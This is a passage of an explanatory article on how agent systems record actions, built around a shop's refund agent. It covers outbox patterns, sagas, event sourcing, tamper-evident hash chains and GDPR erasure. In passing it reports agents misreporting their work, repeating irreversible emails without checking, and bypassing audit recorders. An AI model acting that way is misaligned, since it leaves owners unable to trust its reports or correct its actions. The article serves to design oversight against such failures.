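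The scheme also depends on a failed step leaving nothing behind. A failed database transaction does leave nothing behind, which is why the saga compensates T₂ and T₁ but not T₃, but a call that timed out may have taken effect. If the provider did pay the $20.00 and the shop treats T₂ as failed, the saga never reverses the payment. If the shop compensates to be safe, it may charge the customer for a refund she never got. The shop has to find out what happened before it continues the saga or rolls it back, or use a compensation that first checks whether the refund exists.

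### The states a record needs

Each technique supplies part of what the shop's record was missing. The outbox row shows that the shop meant to pay, the key connects later attempts to the same refund, and the saga log connects the refund to anything that offsets it. With invented times and numbers, the record for order 7802 could develop as follows:

| Time | Entry in the shop's record | State of the refund |
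|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Refund $20.00 on order 7802, key R-7802, saved together with the change to the order | Intended |
| 14:00:01 | Attempt 1 starts | Attempted, outcome unknown |
| 14:00:31 | Attempt 1: no answer within 30 seconds | Attempted, outcome unknown |
| 14:05:00 | Attempt 2 starts, key R-7802 | Attempted, outcome unknown |
| 14:05:01 | Provider returns refund number 5512, dated 14:00:02 | Confirmed |

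The relay writes the "attempt" entry before it calls the provider, for the same reason that a database writes its log first. If the relay crashes between the entry and the call, the record shows an unknown outcome for a request that was never sent, and the shop has to make an unnecessary check. If the relay called the provider first, a crash could leave the record at "intended" when the money had already moved.

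The timeout at 14:00:31 adds information but doesn't change the state. Many logs get this wrong because a program that receives an error tends to record a failure. An error message from the server is no better evidence of failure than a timeout. In LIMBO, some services returned a general server error after carrying out the request, and the leading models caused a duplicate in 8% of those runs.

A record needs five states, each with its own standard of evidence:

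| State | Evidence | What the owner can safely do |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A saved instruction and no attempt | Cancel it |
| Attempted, outcome unknown | An attempt and no conclusive answer | Repeat it with the same valid key, ask the provider, or wait |
| Confirmed | The provider's own reference for the effect | Rely on it, and reverse it only by a new action |
| Failed | A final refusal, or confirmation from the provider that the request can no longer take effect | Make a new request |
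| Compensated | References for both the effect and the action that offset it | Treat the matter as settled, with both effects on file |

Recording a refund as failed requires stronger evidence than people usually ask for. According to Zhu and colleagues, a provider's list of refunds can be accurate about the present while an older request is still in progress, so an empty list doesn't prove that the refund failed. Withdrawing the agent's permission may not rule out a later refund either, because some providers check permission when they accept a request, and a refund accepted before the withdrawal can still go through.

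Suppose the owner finds out on Wednesday that the shop charged order 7802 only once. She asks the customer to pay the $20.00 again, and the customer agrees. The new charge gets its own key and goes through the same states, possibly including an unknown outcome. The refund can become "compensated" only when the provider confirms the new charge, and the entry for refund 5512 stays in the record.

An outcome can also stay unknown permanently if the provider offers neither keys nor a reliable way to check it. Zhu and colleagues keep such cases separate from both completed and compensated work. Their experiments suggest that an agent shouldn't manage these states alone. Two small models working from the available evidence reached a verified completion in 9 of 58 test cases, and in 30 when a planning program advised them on what to do next. In a separate comparison without language models, simple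 fixed rules did as well as the planner. But the planner had a list of everything that could have gone wrong, which a real shop wouldn't have.

### Agent systems that use these ideas

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a research prototype that treats a whole agent task as one transaction. It sits between the agent and its tools. Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a private copy, called shadow state, that only the agent can read. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, Cordon puts the action in an outbox and records its destination, content, permission, idempotency key and status, and which earlier results it came from. At the end of the task, Cordon checks everything together. If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes real and releases the actions in the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

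Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarizes them, and prepares a chat message for the team. Each step is reasonable, but the message may contain the key. Cordon has tracked the path from the logs to the message, so it can hold the message back.

After a crash, Cordon follows rules much like those for the refund. It aborts a task automatically only if no command had begun to leave results. If commands ran partway, it requests manual review. It resends a released message only with evidence that the earlier dispatch didn't complete.

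The main test used 45 workflows, each with a risky action. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45 actions. Existing kinds of defense, adapted for the test, stopped 14 beforehand and detected 5 too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers made the workflows by combining nine categories of existing defense with five kinds of risk, such as deleting many files or writing to sensitive settings, and modeled them on tasks in common benchmarks. The risks are therefore the ones Cordon checks for, and all the runs used one language model. The result shows that checking a whole task catches problems that narrower checks miss, but a company shouldn't expect it to stop every risky action.

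Cordon did not lower the agent's scores on ordinary tasks. The agent scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations, and 100% both ways on part of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line. The perfect scores suggest that those tasks were too easy to reveal a small loss. In the risky workflows, a policy of approving every flagged action raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

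In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon also restored the files in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Two standard commands of Git, a program that tracks versions of files, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could never continue. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials. These trials involved only local files, where a complete undo is possible. For messages already released, Chen and colleagues promise only a record and support for compensation, and tools that bypass Cordon may get no protection. Trofimov and Novikov add that Cordon's protection against duplicates depends on tools that tolerate repeats. If the shop's provider ignored keys, Cordon could delay the $20.00 refund but couldn't resolve the timeout.

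*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) organizes several agents' work as a saga. In its travel example, each booking comes with a cancellation, subject to the airline's fees or the hotel's policy. The log holds each operation's inputs, outputs and status, the action that would reverse it, the operations that depend on it, and the model's stated reasons. Saga logs don't usually include reasons. They would help an owner who wants to know why the agent merged two customer records, but they are still the model's own account.

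The paper's experiments tested planning. In one, language models had to organize a family's Thanksgiving dinner and revise the plan when a flight was delayed. Claude 3.7's plan sent the cook away while the turkey was in the oven, although the instructions forbade it. To address such errors, SagaLLM uses separate agents that store the constraints and check the plan. Compensation here meant canceling parts of a schedule. The experiments did not test recovering a payment or withdrawing a message, so they provide little evidence of how SagaLLM would handle either.

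A saga also responds only to detected failures. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a travel date of June 14 and spends several seconds preparing the booking, while the user changes the date to June 21. The agent books the 14th, and every step succeeds, so no compensation runs.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts the four guarantees of database transactions to agents: atomicity (all or nothing), consistency (the result obeys the rules), isolation (parallel work doesn't interfere) and durability (finished work survives a crash). The system divides a task into rounds of exploring, acting and checking, and keeps a round's results only if they pass the check. Otherwise it discards them and tries again, up to a limit. On 104 data analysis tasks, it scored 74.6%, while Claude Code, a widely used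 agent, scored 64.0% with the same language model. With a stronger model, the gap shrank to about three points. In a smaller test, letting failed rounds affect later ones lowered the score by about 12 points.

These tasks took place in a workspace where a failed attempt can disappear. Sun and colleagues' definition includes outside actions and calls for rolling back what can be recovered and compensating for the rest, but they didn't test any outside actions. In their system, "commit" means that a result passed the checks, based partly on a small language model's confidence in it. This kind of commit is useful for an analysis, but it wouldn't show whether a refund reached the customer. More broadly, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

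### Whether an email can commit

An email is a harder case for these ideas than a refund, because a later email can't cancel it. The shop's software also has to pass the message to a mail service, which passes it to the customer's mail server. That server may put it in her inbox or her spam folder, and she may not read it.

Before the first handover, "commit" has a clear meaning. The shop can save the message in its outbox in the same transaction as the related data, then hold it for as long as it likes or delete it without anyone noticing. Once the shop releases the message, it can't take it back. Holding the email until the provider has confirmed the refund would also keep the agent from announcing a refund that never went through.

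Releasing the email and issuing the refund can't be a single all-or-nothing step. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a crash between two irreversible actions on different services can leave one done without the other, unless the services offer a way to prepare both and then commit them together. Mail services and payment providers generally don't. The shop therefore has to choose which action it would rather risk completing alone, and a refund without an email is easier to put right than the reverse. Some emails can't wait at all, such as an agent's price offer to a supplier, which the agent has to send to learn the answer.

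After a message is released from the outbox, an idempotency key helps only if the mail service accepts one, and it covers only the handover to that service. In LIMBO, the mail service didn't accept idempotency keys, and sent messages took two minutes to appear in the list of sent mail. The agents were no more careful with actions they couldn't undo. After an unclear error, they repeated emails and comments without checking whether the first attempt had worked in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions, a difference that could be due to chance.

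For an email, "confirmed" can mean only that the mail service accepted the message, and the entry should give the service's message number and the address. The shop shouldn't write "customer informed", because it has no evidence of that. If a bounce notice arrives an hour later, the shop should record it in a new entry and keep the first, because the mail service did accept the message but the customer still doesn't know about her refund.

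## Event sourcing: named events instead of before-and-after differences

The shop's record for the refund on order 7802 gained a new entry at each step, and a reader could work out the refund's state from the entries. An application that uses event sourcing handles all its data this way. It stores every change as an event, keeps the events in order, and computes the current state from them.

Fowler's *Event Sourcing* (2005) explains the design with a program that tracks ships. An ordinary program stores each ship's latest position, so when the *King Roy* sails from San Francisco to Hong Kong, the new position replaces the old one. An event-sourced program also stores the departure and the arrival. Fowler notes that a log file could do this too, but the key difference is that in event sourcing only events can change a ship's position. An engineer could therefore delete all the positions and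 rebuild them from the events, or find out where every ship was on a given day.

Greg Young, a software architect, arrived at the design while working on algorithmic trading, according to InfoQ's *The Basics of Event Sourcing and Some CQRS* (2014). In a talk that year, he asked who in the audience had an audit log, and who could prove it was correct (*Transcript of Greg Young's Talk at Code on the Beach 2014*, Young, 2021). An application doesn't normally read its own audit log, so the log can omit changes for years without causing a fault. If the application instead computes its data from the log, a missing event makes a balance or stock figure wrong, and someone is likely to notice.

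Young had earlier worked on horse-betting systems in which local computers held bets on six races until the fourth race was over. A developer used the delay to edit a bet on disk so that it named the first four winners. Young argues that keeping events on write-once storage would have prevented this. An attacker could still add a false event, but the false event would stay in the log.

### Computing the state

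Event sourcing separates commands from events. A command is a request, such as "merge customer 118 into customer 104", and the application may refuse it, perhaps because customer 118 is disputing a payment. An event records something that has happened, and a domain event names it in business terms, such as "customers merged". An agent's tool call is a command, so a log of tool calls shows what the agent requested, not necessarily what changed.

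Four events are enough to compute the loyalty points of the shop's two customers:

| Event | Points after the event |
|---|---|
| *Start* | none |
| 1. PointsEarned: customer 104, 40 points | 104: 40 |
| 2. PointsEarned: customer 118, 25 points | 104: 40; 118: 25 |
| 3. CustomersMerged: 118 into 104 | 104: 65 |
| 4. PointsEarned: customer 104, 10 points | 104: 75 |

The program needs a rule for each type of event. PointsEarned adds points to a balance. CustomersMerged adds one customer's balance to the other's and deletes the first customer. If *f* stands for these rules, *s* for a state and *e* for an event, then *s*ₙ = *f*(*s*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), starting from an empty state *s*₀. Programmers call this calculation a left fold, and Young describes current state as "a left fold of previous behaviours".

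A program that has to process millions of events can save a snapshot, a copy of the state after a certain event. With a snapshot taken after event 3, it needs to apply only event 4 to get 75 points. Nobody changes past events, so the snapshot stays valid until a programmer changes the rules. The program then has to discard it and start again from the first event. Young also recommends a separate sequence of events, or stream, for each customer or document, which might leave only 20 events to replay. A merge fits this scheme badly because it belongs to two customers' streams.

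Suppose the owner finds out that customers 104 and 118 are different people. Replaying the events without event 3 gives 50 points to customer 104 and 25 to customer 118. Fowler lists this kind of correction among the main uses of event sourcing. However, the result could still be wrong, because after the merge the shop had only one customer number to credit. If the original customer 118 made the last purchase, event 4 names the wrong customer, and the replay repeats the mistake.

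To correct the live data, the owner would leave event 3 in place and add an event that reverses the merge. Young compares this with accounting. An accountant who transfers $10,000 instead of $1,000 could take back $9,000, but usually takes back the full $10,000 and then transfers $1,000. An auditor can then see that the first two entries cancel out and that the third is the intended transfer.

Young uses the term "projection" for code that turns events into a particular view of the data. The points table is one projection, and a list of old customer numbers with their replacements could be another. He gives the example of a business that wants to know which items customers remove from their carts in the five minutes before they pay. A database that stores only the final contents of each cart has no past data for this report, since adding three items and removing one leaves the same cart as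 adding two. With stored events, a new projection can start from the first event and produce the report for any past date.

Events are slow to search, because finding every customer named Greg means replaying every customer's events. Event-sourced systems therefore usually keep separate databases for queries, which the projections update. This separation of reading from writing is called command query responsibility segregation (CQRS). The query databases can lag behind the events, so the owner might look up customer 118 just after the merge and still find her.

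### One event or four row changes

An event-sourced shop could store the merge as one event. A shop that keeps a generic history of created, updated and deleted rows, such as a change data capture stream, would store four entries.

| Domain event | Generic diff |
|---|---|
| CustomersMerged: removed 118, kept 104; moved orders 7412, 7563 and 7698; reason: same phone number | Order 7412: customer 118 → 104 |
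| | Order 7563: customer 118 → 104 |
| | Order 7698: customer 118 → 104 |
| | Customer 118: deleted, with the row's old contents |

The event makes it easier to find out what happened. If a customer asks where her three orders went, the owner can answer from one entry, whereas the four row changes don't show that a merge took place. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern* gives "AddedItemToOrder" as an example of an event that stands for a set of changes. Events are also easier for other programs to use. A program that notifies customers about merges can wait for a CustomersMerged event, but with row changes it would have to guess which combinations of updates and deletions amount to a merge.

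The generic diff needs no design, whereas a developer must choose the name and fields of every domain event and write code to produce it. Anything the developer overlooks is missing from the event. Suppose customer 118's row included a note that the shop owed her a replacement mug, and the merge code kept only customer 104's notes. CustomersMerged has no field for notes, so it doesn't show the loss. The diff includes the note in the deleted row if the database logs old values. In a fully event-sourced shop, the note would also survive in the earlier event that added it, but many applications produce events alongside an ordinary database that overwrites its rows.

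A diff also can't misname a change, because it doesn't name it. "CustomersMerged" implies that the two records belonged to one person. If the agent matched them by the phone number of an office where both customers worked, the event records a mistaken conclusion as fact, while the diff still correctly shows that three orders moved from one customer record to the other. A vague event, such as "CustomerUpdated" with the new row attached, can be worse than a diff because it omits both the purpose of the change and the old values.

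For agents, the choice between named events and diffs depends largely on the tools. If the agent calls `merge_customers`, the developer of that tool can define the event and have the tool fill in the order numbers. If the agent has a general tool for running database commands, nobody has defined an event for what it does, so the agent would have to name its own changes. Agents often misreport their work, so generic diffs are the safer record.

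A shop can also keep both the event and the diff and compare them. The event lists three orders and a removed customer, and the diff should contain exactly those changes. If a program finds a changed row that no event covers, such as an address overwritten during the merge, it can flag the row for the owner. This gives her a readable account and a check on whether it is complete.

### Changing the format of old events

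Events remain in storage while the software around them changes. A shop might start with a CustomersMerged event that has two customer numbers and add a field for the reason a year later. Every program that reads the log then has to handle merges with and without a reason.

*An empirical characterization of event sourced systems and their schema evolution* (Overeem, Spoor and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 25 engineers and an examination of 19 event-sourced systems, ranging from appointment scheduling to payment processing. Where a figure was reported, systems had between 20 and 450 event types. The engineers described five challenges, and changing event formats was among the hardest. The others were a steep learning curve, a lack of suitable technology, the need to rebuild projections, and data privacy, which conflicts with keeping events forever.

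The engineers had several ways to handle a new format. They could give the event a version number and keep code for each version, or write tolerant programs, which ignore unknown fields and fill in missing ones with default values. They could also use upcasting, which converts an old event to the new format whenever a program reads it, so only the conversion code has to handle old versions. Or they could copy the whole log and convert every event. Overeem and colleagues recommend starting with version numbers and tolerant programs and moving on to upcasting and copying later. None of these methods can supply information that nobody recorded. A merge from the first year will never have a recorded reason, and a default value such as "duplicate" would be made up.

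Eight of the 19 systems never altered old events, three altered them occasionally but kept permanent backups of the originals, and eight altered them without keeping permanent backups. Overeem and colleagues conclude that the last eight don't have a complete audit trail. Teams seem more likely to preserve the original events if they chose event sourcing partly for auditing. Eight of the nine systems where auditing was a reason either never altered events or kept permanent backups, compared with three of the other ten.

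None of the 19 systems had gone back to storing only the current state, although most engineers said they wouldn't use event sourcing everywhere because of the added complexity. The engineers volunteered, and the researchers found many of them through online groups for event sourcing, so the study was unlikely to reach teams that had given it up.

The rules that process events change too. In Fowler's example, a charge is $10 before November 18 and $15 afterward. A program that replays old events has to apply the rule from the time of each event, so programmers must keep the old rules in the code. If the shop used to let a merged customer keep only the higher of the two point balances, replaying an old merge with today's rule would give her points she never had. The shop could avoid this by storing the resulting balance in the event, but that would make the event more like a diff.

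### Agents with event logs

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system for running agents that stores goals, rules, tool calls and results as events in one log. ActiveGraph computes a graph of linked objects from the log. When the graph changes in certain ways, it runs pieces of code called behaviors, which can call a model or a tool and add more events.

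Each event has an identifier, a type, an actor, a time, and a "caused by" link to the event that triggered it. In the demonstration, agents research three invented companies for an investor. A reader can start from a claim in the final memo, such as that Northwind Robotics' quarterly revenue grew by 28%, and follow the links to the question it answers, the document it came from and the model call that produced it. The shop could use these links to connect a refund email to the refund, and the refund to the owner's instruction. The links don't show whether a step was a reasonable response to the event that triggered it.

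ActiveGraph saves every response from a model or tool with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the request. During replay, it looks up the hash and uses the saved response, because a model may answer the same request differently the next time. For tool calls, the hash covers the tool's name and arguments. Two checks on the same refund would therefore have the same hash, even if the first returned "pending" and the second "paid", so replay needs another way to tell them apart.

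When replaying a log in permissive mode, ActiveGraph reuses the responses whose hashes match and makes new calls for requests that a developer has edited. In strict mode, it runs the behaviors again, compares the new events with the logged ones, and stops at the first difference. A difference can reveal, for instance, that a behavior read the computer's clock directly, which gives a different result every time. A successful strict replay shows that the code produces the same log from the same saved responses, but not that the responses were correct or that the model would give them again.

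The demonstration produced 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and Nakajima got the same counts when he ran it again. But the program used saved responses for all these calls and never contacted a model or an outside service, so the run shows that the mechanism works with recorded responses. Nakajima states that he did not evaluate whether ActiveGraph helps agents do better work, and he lists changes to event formats as a continuing burden.

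dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, gives the agent less freedom. The agent can't write files or log entries itself. It proposes a change in a fixed format, and an ordinary program called the orchestrator checks the proposal, writes the files, adds the events and updates a list of tasks. Because the orchestrator makes the change and also records it, the log doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it wrote.

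ESAA's first version had 15 event types, including one for each file write. Dos Santos Filho used it to build a landing page, and the log held 49 events for nine tasks. In a second project, a clinic dashboard, four agents worked on 50 tasks, and the log had only five event types: starting a new task list, making a task ready, claiming a task, completing it, and finishing a phase. He argues that a reader can infer file writes from the claim and completion of a task, so leaving them out shortens the log without losing essential traceability.

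The published examples don't support this. A "complete" entry in the dashboard log contains the time, the task, the agent and a result such as "Rules documented: true", but no file name or content. A reader could infer at most that the agent wrote something between the two entries. The system's verification step recomputes the task list from the log and compares hashes, but the hash covers the task list and not the contents of the files. Verification would still pass if someone replaced a finished file with an empty one. The paper also counts 31 finished tasks but only 30 completion events. One task may have been finished when the log began, but a reader can't confirm this from the published entries.

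The shorter log saved little space, since all 86 events took up about 15 KB. An entry for each write with the file's name and a hash of its contents would have added perhaps a few more kilobytes, and a reader could then have checked every file against the log. Even the full version may miss a write, because in the paper's processing steps the orchestrator writes the files before it adds the events, so a crash in between would leave a changed file without an entry. Elsewhere the paper requires an event to come before any irreversible effect, which is the order databases use.

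*ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) adapts the same researcher's design into a shared memory for coding agents from different companies. It copies their visible conversations into a single log so one agent can continue where another stopped. The log of its own development ran into the problem of changing formats within 570 events. The early events had no field for the agent, so about 120 of the 570 can't be attributed to one, and the commands that read the log needed extra code to handle them. The log also leaves out tool calls, so an agent that takes over could read that another agent had said it would fix a file, but would have to check the file to see whether it did.

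OpenHands is a widely used open-source system for coding agents. Its log records every message, tool call and result as a separate event that the software never changes. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the time and storage this takes, measured by replaying 39,870 events from 433 coding tasks. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds, and the median conversation took up 380 KB. Recovering from a crash took a median of 7.4 milliseconds, and 32.1 milliseconds for the longest conversation, which had 358 events. These delays are negligible because a single model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds.

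During recovery, OpenHands searches for tool calls without a matching result. These correspond to the state "attempted, outcome unknown" in the shop's record. The software still has to find out what each call did.

During the 15 days when both versions of OpenHands served users, the new version also had 61% fewer system-caused failures than the old one, 30.0 per thousand conversations instead of 78.0. Wang and colleagues attribute the eliminated failures to running the agent and its tools in the same place, which removed the network connection between them, so the event log didn't cause the improvement.

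These papers show that event logs for agents add little overhead and that software can rebuild a run from them. None of them tested whether people find errors sooner with such a log, or whether they understand a named event better than a list of changed rows. The claim that domain events are easier to review is therefore plausible but unproven for agents. A test could give reviewers the same faulty run as named events and as changed rows, then measure how many errors they find and how long it takes.

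### Replay and the outside world

Replay rebuilds the data that an application computes from its events, but it can't rebuild anything outside the application. It can do harm if it repeats calls to outside systems. Fowler warns that if processing an event sends a message to another company's system, that system can't distinguish a replay from the original processing. His solution is to send all outside calls through a single piece of software, called a gateway, that blocks them during a replay.

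A replay must also use outside information as it was when the event was first processed. If the shop converted a refund into euros on December 5, a replay on December 20 must use the December 5 exchange rate. Fowler suggests that the gateway save each answer and reuse it during replays, and ActiveGraph does the same with model responses.

Replaying a log after a bug fix can make a record less accurate. Suppose the shop's code calculated refunds incorrectly and paid a customer $20.00 instead of $12.00. If the log contains only the instruction to refund the order, replaying it with the corrected code changes the amount in the shop's data to $12.00, although the customer still has $20.00. Fowler notes that the gateway would have to work out the difference between what happened with the bug and what should have happened. A simpler protection is to store the provider's confirmed amount in the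 event, so that later versions of the code don't recalculate it.

ActiveGraph can also branch a run to try an alternative. Nakajima calls this a fork. The fork reuses the saved responses up to a chosen event and runs live from there. If the owner forked the shop's run just before the refund to see what a different instruction would have done, the agent could issue a real refund again, so she would first have to connect the fork to a test version of the payment service.

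Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe this limit in *L3M*, an Amazon system that also computes an agent's conversation from a log. After a crash, L3M restores the conversation, but someone may still have to check an outside call that was under way. It can also return an agent to an earlier point by adding an entry to the log and restoring the files it has saved, but it can't take back a web request.

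Outside systems also keep changing after the last recorded event. If the customer's bank later returns the refund, every replay will still show it as confirmed until the shop checks with the provider again and records the result as a new event.

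## Append-only records and the right to erasure

An event-sourced application keeps every event, and the engineers Overeem and colleagues interviewed listed data privacy among the resulting difficulties. The shop's refund record has the same problem. If a customer disputes a refund, the owner needs a record that nobody could have altered unnoticed. But the record may contain the customer's name, address and complaints, and European law can require the shop to erase them.

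### How a hash chain reveals an edit

Write-once storage is the most direct protection for a record because nobody can change or delete an entry, at least until a set date. This also means the shop can't remove a customer's address before then.

In a hash chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so edits are possible but detectable. A hash function computes the fingerprints. It always gives the same fingerprint for the same data, and a good hash function makes it practically impossible to find different data with that fingerprint.

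The example below uses a toy function that a reader can check by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the numbers in the entry and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merged customer 118 into customer 104 | 000 | 222 |
| 2 | Refunded order 7731, 4800 cents | 222 | 197 |
| 3 | Refund on order 7802, 2000 cents, failed | 197 | 393 |

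For entry 2, 3 × 222 + 7731 + 4800 = 13,197, which gives the fingerprint 197. If somebody changes the refund from 4800 to 8400 cents, the sum becomes 16,797 and the fingerprint 797. Entry 3 still contains 197, so a program that checks the chain finds a mismatch. The intruder can hide the edit by writing 797 into entry 3 and recalculating that entry's fingerprint, which becomes 193. This makes the chain consistent again, and only someone who had recorded the original last fingerprint, 393, elsewhere could discover the change. Editing entry 3 takes even less work, since no later entry contains its fingerprint.

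The toy function has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so some edits don't change the fingerprint. For example, raising the refund by $10.00 adds 1,000 to the sum and leaves the fingerprint at 197. SHA-256, a widely used function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints.

An intact chain doesn't show that its entries are true or that none are missing, as with the harness that sealed its own false records. The toy chain verifies even though entry 3 lists the refund as failed when the customer has the money.

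### Signatures, trees and outside anchors

A chain protects against an intruder who can rewrite all of it only if the intruder can't reach the latest fingerprint. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, does this with digital signatures in CloudTrail, which logs actions in a customer's AWS account. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that each digest file covers the log files delivered during the last hour and contains their names and fingerprints, along with the previous digest file's signature.

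AWS signs each digest file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A checking program verifies the digest file's signature, compares each log file with its recorded fingerprint, and moves on to the previous digest file. A shop administrator who edits a log file could calculate a new fingerprint but couldn't sign a new digest file. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, customers who set up logging in the web console get digest files by default, while those who use the command line must request them.

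According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the check shows whether a log file changed after CloudTrail delivered it, so it doesn't cover errors or omissions before delivery. The customer also has to trust AWS, which holds the private key.

A Merkle tree lets the shop prove to a customer that one entry is in the log without showing her the whole log. The shop takes the fingerprints of entries A, B, C and D, combines A's with B's and C's with D's into two new fingerprints, and combines those into a single one called the root. To prove that B is in the log, it gives the customer entry B, the fingerprint of A, and the combined fingerprint of C and D. She calculates the root and compares it with the one the shop published earlier. For a log of 100 entries, she needs at most seven fingerprints besides the entry.

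The shop could still keep two internally consistent versions of its log and show one to the customer and the other to an auditor. To prevent this, the shop can use anchoring, which means regularly depositing its latest fingerprint or root in a place where the shop can't change it, such as with a timestamping service or on a public blockchain, a shared database that many independent computers maintain. A second version of the log would not match the deposited value.

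### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these techniques in a prototype for agents. The recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight fields. For the refund on order 7802, they might contain the following:

| Field | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Intent | The agent proposes to refund $20.00 |
| Policy evaluation | The shop's refund limit allows it, and the version of that rule |
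| Human approval | Who approved it, what question they saw, and when |
| Execution | The exact request to the payment provider |
| Effects | No answer within 30 seconds |
| Context provenance | Fingerprints of the order data the agent read, and whether it worked in the live shop or a test copy |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent's software and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent passed on the task, if any, and with what authority |

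The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because the reasoning varies between models and versions. It chains the events, groups every 100 into a Merkle tree, and links each root to the one before. It then writes the linked root, but no event content, to a blockchain.

Each event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. These figures are totals, although the paper describes them as what the system adds. Logging without protection took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one event in 100 took about 30 milliseconds because it completed a group and the recorder had to prepare a signed deposit. Both delays are negligible compared with a call to a payment provider.

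At the fees the researchers assumed, depositing roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. An agent that produced one event per second would make a deposit every 100 seconds. An intruder who takes over the machine could still falsify events recorded since the last deposit, and any later ones.

Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events in four ways, each at ten positions:

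| Tampering | Hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With blockchain deposits as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Writing a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone missed changes to the last event, as in the toy example. The full system detected everything and raised no false alarms. These results mostly confirm that known constructions work as designed. The researchers didn't compare the recorder with signed digest files like CloudTrail's. They used real agent runs, with 38 events in total, only to measure speed.

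They explicitly don't aim for a complete record, since an agent may reach the payment provider by a route that bypasses the recorder. They suggest running the tool gateway inside protected hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make bypassing the recorder harder, but they haven't built it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They see a use for a public blockchain when organizations dispute an agent's action and haven't agreed beforehand on whom to trust. A small shop is unlikely to need one.

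### Duties to keep records

Some organizations must keep records by law, and the required protection varies. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. According to the eCFR, they must keep information about a customer's account for at least six years after it closes.

Broker-dealers that kept electronic records used to need write-once storage. The SEC staff guide *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a change adopted in October 2022, with compliance required from May 2023, added an alternative. A firm may now use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, when each was made, who made it "if applicable", and whatever else the firm needs to re-create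 the original. The rule doesn't require a hash chain, although a firm could use one to support the trail's authenticity.

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12, European Commission). Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (Article 19, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Organizations that use the systems have a similar six-month duty under Article 26(6), according to the appliedAI Institute. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection.

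These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The shop's refund agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, so the owner would be keeping its log by choice, which may make a customer's erasure request harder to refuse.

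### The duty to erase

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have an organization erase their personal data without undue delay in certain situations. These include cases where the organization no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or where the person withdraws the consent on which the processing relied. Exceptions include data needed to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim, as well as exceptions for freedom of expression, public health, and certain archives and research.

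A legal obligation to keep data justifies refusing an erasure request only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. Tax law, for example, may require the shop to keep the invoice for order 7731. A US rule such as 17a-4 doesn't qualify, so a broker-dealer subject to both that rule and EU law would need another reason to refuse. A current dispute could also justify keeping data, such as the email about the refund for order 7731.

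The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of European data protection authorities, finished its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. The guidelines reject technical impossibility as an excuse for not complying with the GDPR. If the designers provided no way to erase data, an organization may have to delete the whole chain. Under the guidelines, an organization also has to set a retention period based on its purpose for using the data, then delete the data or make it anonymous, rather than keep it for as long as the chain exists.

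Parts of this guidance don't apply to a chain that one organization runs for itself, such as the shop's log. The GDPR still applies to that log, and the EDPB notes that its suggested protections could be useful for any blockchain with personal data. Erasure is easier for the shop than for users of a public blockchain because the shop controls its copies and can delete them.

### Removing data without breaking the log

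The safest method is to keep personal data out of the log from the start. The log entry for the refund email would contain the time, the agent, the mail service's message number and a fingerprint of the text, while the text and address would be in an ordinary database. When a customer asks for erasure, the shop deletes them there and can still verify the chain. The entry then loses most of its meaning, because nobody can check what the email promised.

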